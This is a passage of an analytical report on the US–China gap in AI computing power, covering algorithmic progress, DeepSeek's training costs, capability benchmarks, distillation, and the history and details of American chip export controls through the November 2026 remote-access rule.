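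Companies also need compute to find out what to train. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company that copies a rival's finished method may still need a lot of compute to make it work.

AI agents now do some of this research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. A company with more chips can run more agents, so a lead in hardware could become a lead in algorithms. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from these agents were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change in the next few years.

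Speed in FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run, because agents also need a lot of memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. China has relatively few of the newest chips, so its capacity for running agents probably grew less.

### Better algorithms

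Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have also learned to get the same result with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of between 5.3 and 1.8. Over three years, the slowest rate in that range would reduce the compute needed about sixfold, and the fastest about 150-fold. Amodei, in his essay on export controls, put the rate at about fourfold a year.

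Some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, which favours whoever has the most chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale tests of individual improvements, together with the published literature, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

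A shortage of chips may still push researchers towards methods that need less computing power. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted relatively more towards compressing models and running them efficiently after the American controls of October 2022. The timing is consistent with the controls causing the shift but does not prove that they did. American companies can also read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, so published efficiency gains rarely benefit only one country. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of computing power developed modern language models, scaling laws and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

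### What DeepSeek's 2025 models showed

In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised commentators with R1, a cheap reasoning model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for just $6 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning used to make R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that reinforcement learning at $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000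 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation. If so, the V3 run used about 4 per cent of them for two months.

The compute figure itself is sound. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, close to the result of the formula above. It also scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
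|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same. The comparison flatters DeepSeek, because R1 was a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 was not. But GPT-5 also outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch calls its figures for those two models speculative, and they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Among models of the same period, training compute is a weak guide to which is better.

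Amodei argued in his essay that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs. Epoch's figures suggest that DeepSeek did somewhat better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took an estimated 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 130.0. The March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 with an eighth of the compute. At Amodei's rate, nine months of progress should reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of three. However, the estimate for Claude is also speculative, and DeepSeek may have needed less compute partly because it trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

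R1 also came after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning could be trained in this way. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute. DeepSeek showed that a skilled follower can get close to the best models with far less compute, but it did not show that a follower can take the lead, and it fell further behind during 2025. In January, R1 scored 2 points below OpenAI's o3-mini, released the same month. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, 9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

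### Each country's share of AI compute

The usual baseline comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. They collected public reports on 500 AI supercomputers and found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of March 2025. They estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Chinese owners have good reason to say little about their machines, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

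Newer estimates count chips instead of sites:

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Publicly reported AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Leading AI chips, by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | AI chips, by country of destination | 72% | About 10% |

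Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) bases its ownership figures on chip sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. These figures leave out chips smuggled into China and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate China's computing power. Epoch doubts, however, that smuggling could come close to closing the gap with the United States.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the figures on where AI chips go, which include chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Epoch can track the rest through customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. These records can miss chips that a trader relabels or sends on from a third country. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but these were slower chips.

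The American share of new computing power is rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power. One writer counted chips, including smuggled ones, added an allowance for foreign cloud services, and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. Another added up the work that Chinese AI services must be doing and got 2.8 million. The second writer knew the first result and admits to a lot of guessing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But both estimates are close to the 2.6 million that the Chinese ministry's total implies if it counts 16-bit operations. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026)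 reports that the Institute for Progress expects China to have access to 4.6 million by the end of 2026, including machines abroad.

National totals are a poor guide to who can train the best model. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. The rest runs search engines, advertising and other companies' products. It is therefore better to compare developers, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap between the largest sites is about as wide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

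Chinese developers treat the shortage of computing power as serious. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, they described Huawei's accelerators as about two generations behind the best foreign chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that training the best Chinese models still depends largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips abroad. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan blamed the shortage on limited capital as well as American export controls.

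### The capability gap

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in data up to December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The closest available figure for 2026 compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January, slightly more than the three months and 7 points in an earlier edition of the comparison.

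Some accounts put China much closer to the United States. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford University researchers who concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". One of Stanford's measures is Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464, a lead of 2.7 per cent.

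Expressing the gap as a percentage is misleading because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. A margin of 39 points means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI reports the same 56 per cent for GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version that does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Arena voters evidently miss much of the difference between strong models, so a model could nearly tie on Arena and still be several months behind.

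The differences are easier to see on cyberattack tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on individual hacking skills and on attacks against simulated networks. It put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap had shrunk during the year. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

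In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are the main results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
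| Complete attacks in ten attempts | — | 1 | 6 and 7 (two most capable) |
| Tasks (of 41) in which the model gained the power to run any code on the target | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The last row matters most for security, because an attacker who can run any code on a target controls it. A model that is a few months behind on average can lack this most dangerous skill entirely, then acquire it quickly. Kimi K3 could already attack a small, badly defended simulated network by itself. The assessment is narrow, because no one was defending the network and all 41 tasks concerned one piece of software inside the Chrome browser. It also does not estimate the lag in months.

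These tests also measure only the best models. China could lead in its priorities of efficiency and adoption, which Brookings also stresses, and still be seven months behind on Epoch's index.

### Distillation and the 13-month estimate

The Institute for Progress has tried to explain why such a large difference in compute produces such a small lead. According to Heffernan, the institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute, which alone would put American models about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which leaves a lead of about 6.5 months.

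To distil a rival's model, a company sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. After the release of Kimi K3, Moonshot faced American accusations that it had used distillation attacks. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

The method needs little data. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is less than 1 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. How much ability the new model gains depends on its size and on the subject. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34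 per cent in science.

Epoch concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but not ten. Developers still have to do their own reinforcement learning, and American companies can limit their best models to internal use or selected customers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, which would keep a company from getting those answers to train on.

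A simple formula reproduces the institute's 13 months, though it may not be how the institute got there:

lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold. A 16-fold advantage then equals about 13 months of growth, and each doubling of the advantage adds 3.2 months. Distillation that halves the lead in months effectively reduces the advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, as if Chinese compute had quadrupled. This agrees with Epoch's "several times".

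Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Lead without distillation (months) | Lead with distillation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| US has 7 times China's compute, not 16 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| US has 32 times China's compute | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Algorithms improve 5.3-fold a year | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 17.8 | 8.9 |
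| Distillation is worth twice the compute, not four times | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Distillation is worth ten times the compute | 13.0 | 2.2 |

The estimated lead depends most on the compute ratio and the value of distillation, and both are uncertain. Heffernan says the 16-fold advantage is in training compute, while 80,000 Hours applies the same number to AI computing power in general. Epoch's shares of chips by destination give a ratio of only about seven. With that ratio and a fourfold benefit from distillation, the lead would be under three months, which is shorter than most measured gaps. So either the ratio that matters for training is well above seven, or distillation is worth less than the institute assumes.

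The formula also assumes that both countries have the same algorithms. If American companies had secret methods that doubled the value of their compute, China would be another three months behind. A measured gap of 6.5 months also doesn't prove that distillation is why the lead is shorter than 13 months. Chinese developers learn from published research, hire engineers with experience at American companies and use foreign machines that some estimates miss, all of which would also narrow the gap. The estimate is useful as a rough figure, but it can't show that stopping distillation would double the American lead.

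### What a doubling would buy

On these assumptions, doubling one country's compute shifts the lead by about three months in its favor. If the United States doubled its advantage over China to 32-fold, its lead would grow from 6.5 months to almost ten, or to about eight if distillation kept erasing half of the total. If China doubled its compute instead, the American lead would fall to a little over three months.

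A country would not keep that gain for long after a single large purchase. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country doubled its capacity and then stopped buying, a rival that kept up with the world's growth would erase the benefit in about seven months. To keep the three-month gain, the country would have to maintain twice the capacity it would otherwise have had, year after year.

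Better chips supply only part of this growth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, or grows about 1.6-fold a year. For computing power to grow 3.3-fold a year, the number of chips would also have to double each year. Old chips remain useful, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) finds that developers have used each generation to train leading models for roughly four years. But at that growth rate, the chips that made up the whole stock two years ago would provide only about a tenth of today's computing power.

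Growth may already be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute slowed to the same rate, a doubling would be worth more than four months of lead, and a rival would need about nine months to match it.

The United States is more likely than China to keep the larger share of AI computing power for the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's own usable supply, it estimates, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. China could still get more compute by buying or renting foreign chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought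 the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and it quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap might be widening.

The estimate that a doubling of computing power is worth three months assumes that extra chips in one country do not speed up its progress on algorithms. If AI agents come to do most of the research, extra chips will speed up that progress, and each doubling could then be worth considerably more to the country that has it.

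## What export controls on chips have done

China has received about a tenth of the AI computing power sold since 2022, partly because of American export controls. Before October 2022 the Commerce Department mostly refused licences to particular Chinese organisations, such as supercomputing centres. That month it began restricting whole classes of chips for every buyer in China. It has changed the rules many times since, often because companies had found a legal way round them. The newest rule, issued on 16 November 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

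### How the controls work

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts AI chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × length of the numbers (bits)

A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800. The technical note that GOMSA (2026) reproduces uses the highest score across number formats and excludes extra speed from skipping zeros. Multiplying by the bit length makes most chips comparable whichever format their makers advertise. Nvidia's H100, for example, does 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and half as many at 16, and scores about 15,800 either way.

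Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the limits in force since November 2023. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres. This measure covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips, including those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density between 1.6 and 5.92.

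China could get around these limits by making its own chips, so BIS also restricts the means of making them. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns using light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead exposes some layers several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

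An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep its circuits supplied with data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it. BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the change as an attempt to close loopholes in the earlier controls.

Much of this equipment and memory comes from factories outside the United States. Washington claims authority over foreign goods that contain enough American parts or are made with certain American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the usual minimum is 25 per cent American content, but since December 2024 any American content can bring some chipmaking equipment under the rules.

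When an export requires a licence, BIS can either presume that it will refuse or judge each application case by case. It generally presumes refusal for organisations on the Entity List. The list names specific organisations, so a listed company could trade through a subsidiary that wasn't on it. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). It suspended this rule, called the Affiliates Rule, within six weeks.

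### Changes since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast AI chips with fast links, for equipment going to advanced chip factories, and for parts for Chinese supercomputers |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces link speed; more countries and more equipment covered |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and on more foreign-made equipment; over 140 additions to the Entity List |
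| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences, with caps for most countries (never enforced). A separate rule requires more checks by chip factories |
| April to August 2025 | Licence requirement stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China; the administration then allows them |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales; BIS sets conditions. In July 2026 reports describe shipments as "minimal" |
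| May 2026 | Notice that the licence requirement covers Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies; licences for five more countries; Diffusion Rule rescinded |

The October 2022 rule also covered items for supercomputers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. It defined a supercomputer as a machine with a 64-bit peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in a limited space. LineShine's peak is 27 times that threshold.

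Among chips, the first rule covered only those that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had a slower link. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on these chips. BIS closed the gap a year after the first rule by dropping link speed as a test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports.

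Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and performance density of about 2.9 both fall just outside the second category. The chip does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its memory is faster. A chip generating long answers spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was much better at inference than its TPP suggests.

The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would license the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from them. By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

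The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips below 21,000 TPP, a limit that AMD's MI325X meets at 20,919. A company's shipments to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The applicant must show that the sale won't reduce chip supply for Americans, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip.

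Sales of these chips to China did not jump after the United States allowed them, because the Chinese government preferred to reserve demand for Chinese chipmakers. Some of China's shortage in 2026 was therefore its own government's choice. This also weakens the argument for selling China older chips to keep it dependent on American technology.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026. It took effect that day as an interim final rule, before public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule deals with all three ways that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Chinese companies could still get computing power from chips they couldn't buy. They could rent the chips abroad, divert them through another country, or design their own and have a foreign factory make them.

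National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new licence requirement aimed at the renting of chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

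Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several sites that share work, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. A Chinese company also can't rent through a foreign partner. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also includes customers from other countries that train models for a covered company or supply models to it.

BIS expects chip sellers that sell to a data centre to obtain the centre's checks on its clients, including who owns or controls those clients. If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

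The requirement also applies to chips already installed. BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer, so a data centre in Johor, for example, would need a licence before giving a Chinese customer that much access. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this deadline applies to "significant" computing power, a term the rule does not define.

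Commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS and the system is used for nothing else. A cluster that also trained a chatbot would not qualify. The exemption helps Chinese shopping and video companies with customers abroad.

To limit diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the chips and where they went. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. This requirement probably preserves an older control, because BIS had taken the country out of one of its restricted groups in July.

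The third route led through foreign chip factories. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had already tightened their duties. The rule leaves factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip falls below the limits, and it requires a licence for certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. It also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised" and need individual approval.

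Finally, the new rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule gave close allies nearly free access, gave embargoed countries none, and placed national caps on a middle group. The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The new rule removes the control on weights without replacing it.

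### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. By definition, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of peak, a cluster of that size would do this much work in 90 days:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 70 per cent of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3. At the limit, the full run would take a little over four months, and Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. Because the limit is on speed and not on total work, a customer just below it could train one model of V3's size after another, but could not also run the experiments that take up most of a leading developer's computing power.

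A cluster at this limit is very small by industry standards. Five of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks exceed the limit, and 758 H100s need little more than 1 megawatt of power. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the limit.

Newer chips make the limit tighter for some work. National Law Review gives Nvidia's B300 a TPP of 54,000, so 223 of them exceed the limit. That score comes from 4-bit operations, at which the B300 is unusually fast. At 16 bits, 223 B300s are about a third slower than 758 H100s.

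Lawyers describe the counting differently. WilmerHale says BIS adds up what all covered companies use at a site, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put the site over the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company's access. Either way, a Chinese company may be able to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres, which would suit a chatbot service better than training.

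The largest gap is in the United States itself. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. BIS may also lack the authority for part of what the rule does cover. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that providing computing power is a service outside the export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it the authority. The House has passed such a bill, according to the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, but the Senate has not.

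BIS maintains that some of this was always illegal. On 31 May 2026 it gave notice that chips for Chinese-owned subsidiaries need licences wherever the subsidiary is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates that requirement to 17 November 2023. In November 2026 BIS added that the same 2023 rule covers exports to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power, and it told violators to report themselves. A company that relied on the earlier advice about services has a reasonable complaint, and courts may have to settle it.

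### Chinese production of chips and memory

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Together, those 600,000 chips would have the computing power of slightly under half a million H100s.

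The estimates differ partly because not all of Huawei's silicon came from China. Another Chinese company ordered more than 2 million dies from Taiwan's TSMC that ended up with Huawei. Each 910C contains two dies. TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024, and the January 2025 rule on factories followed. Huawei was still using up this stock in 2025, so high output that year is weak evidence that SMIC can replace TSMC.

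Huawei's published plans also suggest difficulty making chips. Its new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. That is also well below the 910C's 12,000 to 13,000, although companies normally replace a chip with a faster one. Huawei may have chosen a smaller design that SMIC can make in larger numbers. It plans to join thousands of these chips with fast optical links.

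High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the main Chinese maker of HBM, could supply enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei had stockpiled Samsung's HBM before the December 2024 export control, and it now designs its own. Because of this shortage, Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 unless it gets foreign memory.

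All of these figures are hard to reconcile with China's official statistics. The industry ministry's total rose by about 1,540 exaflop/s in the year to September 2026, equal to 1.5 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations. Huawei's planned output would supply about a third of that. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators, but they compete for the same factories and memory. Either Chinese production is higher than foreign analysts think, many of the chips are foreign, the official total is inflated, or some combination of the three is true.

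The controls on equipment have not stopped China from buying large amounts of it. China bought $49.6 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of it was legal, because buyers stocked up before new rules took effect and older production lines need fewer licences. Other sales broke the rules. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, paid BIS $252 million in February 2026 for sending machines worth $126 million to a listed Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022.

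Chip design software also reached China despite the controls. Cadence, a maker of chip design tools, admitted to violating export controls 56 times between 2015 and 2020. It had sold to China's National University of Defense Technology under an alias while the university was replacing Intel's accelerators with its own. Cadence paid BIS a $95 million penalty, but only in 2025.

### Smuggling and prosecutions

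The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips after their first sale. If all 140,000 were H100-class chips, they would be about 5 per cent of the 2.6 million implied by China's official total, but still enough to build several clusters larger than the one DeepSeek used for V3.

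In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In American warehouses, members of the smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Trump said the same day as the announcement that China could buy H200s legally.

A larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a plan to send them to China. At roughly $40,000 per GPU, that would be about 60,000 GPUs, though the charges do not establish that all of them reached China. If prosecutors prove even half of the alleged diversion, estimates near the bottom of the think tank's range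 are too low.

American and Asian authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In a joint statement quoted by The Korea Times, the US Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. They said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, that American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites, and that the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The departments promised action on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

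Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry is looking into whether companies re-exported chips from the country.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies could rent the best American chips instead of smuggling them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Three gigawatts could run about 2 million H100s, although much of the space holds ordinary servers.

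Asia Society found that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on chips abroad, so renting chips may now matter more for these models than smuggling them. The November rule could therefore hurt the developers more than any earlier change, if BIS enforces it and refuses most licences. But BIS has promised only to judge applications case by case, and in the same week Trump suggested that China might buy Blackwells in a few years.

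For the United States, a rented chip has one advantage over a sold or smuggled one, which is that the operator can see who is paying and can cut off access. If Chinese developers respond to the rule by buying more smuggled chips, the United States will know less about how they use them. The rule would still have raised their costs, because assembling 50,000 smuggled GPUs in one building is much harder than renting that many.

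### How much of the shortage comes from the controls

Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to its having been trained with less compute than American rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20 per cent or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

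Chinese AI companies have a reason to blame a chip shortage for models that fall short of the best, but they also have reasons to hide a shortage, since they need to attract customers and investors. Their statements are consistent with each other and with estimates of how few chips China has.

It is less clear how much of the shortage the controls caused, because lower spending could explain most of the gap by itself. Chinese internet companies were expected to spend about a tenth as much on data centres in 2026 as the big American firms, and China has received about a seventh as much AI computing power.

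But spending also depends on which chips companies can buy. Tencent cut its investment plans in late 2025, citing the supply of AI chips. Without controls, Chinese companies would probably have spent more, and they would have got better chips for the same money. The controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, but nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much.

### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

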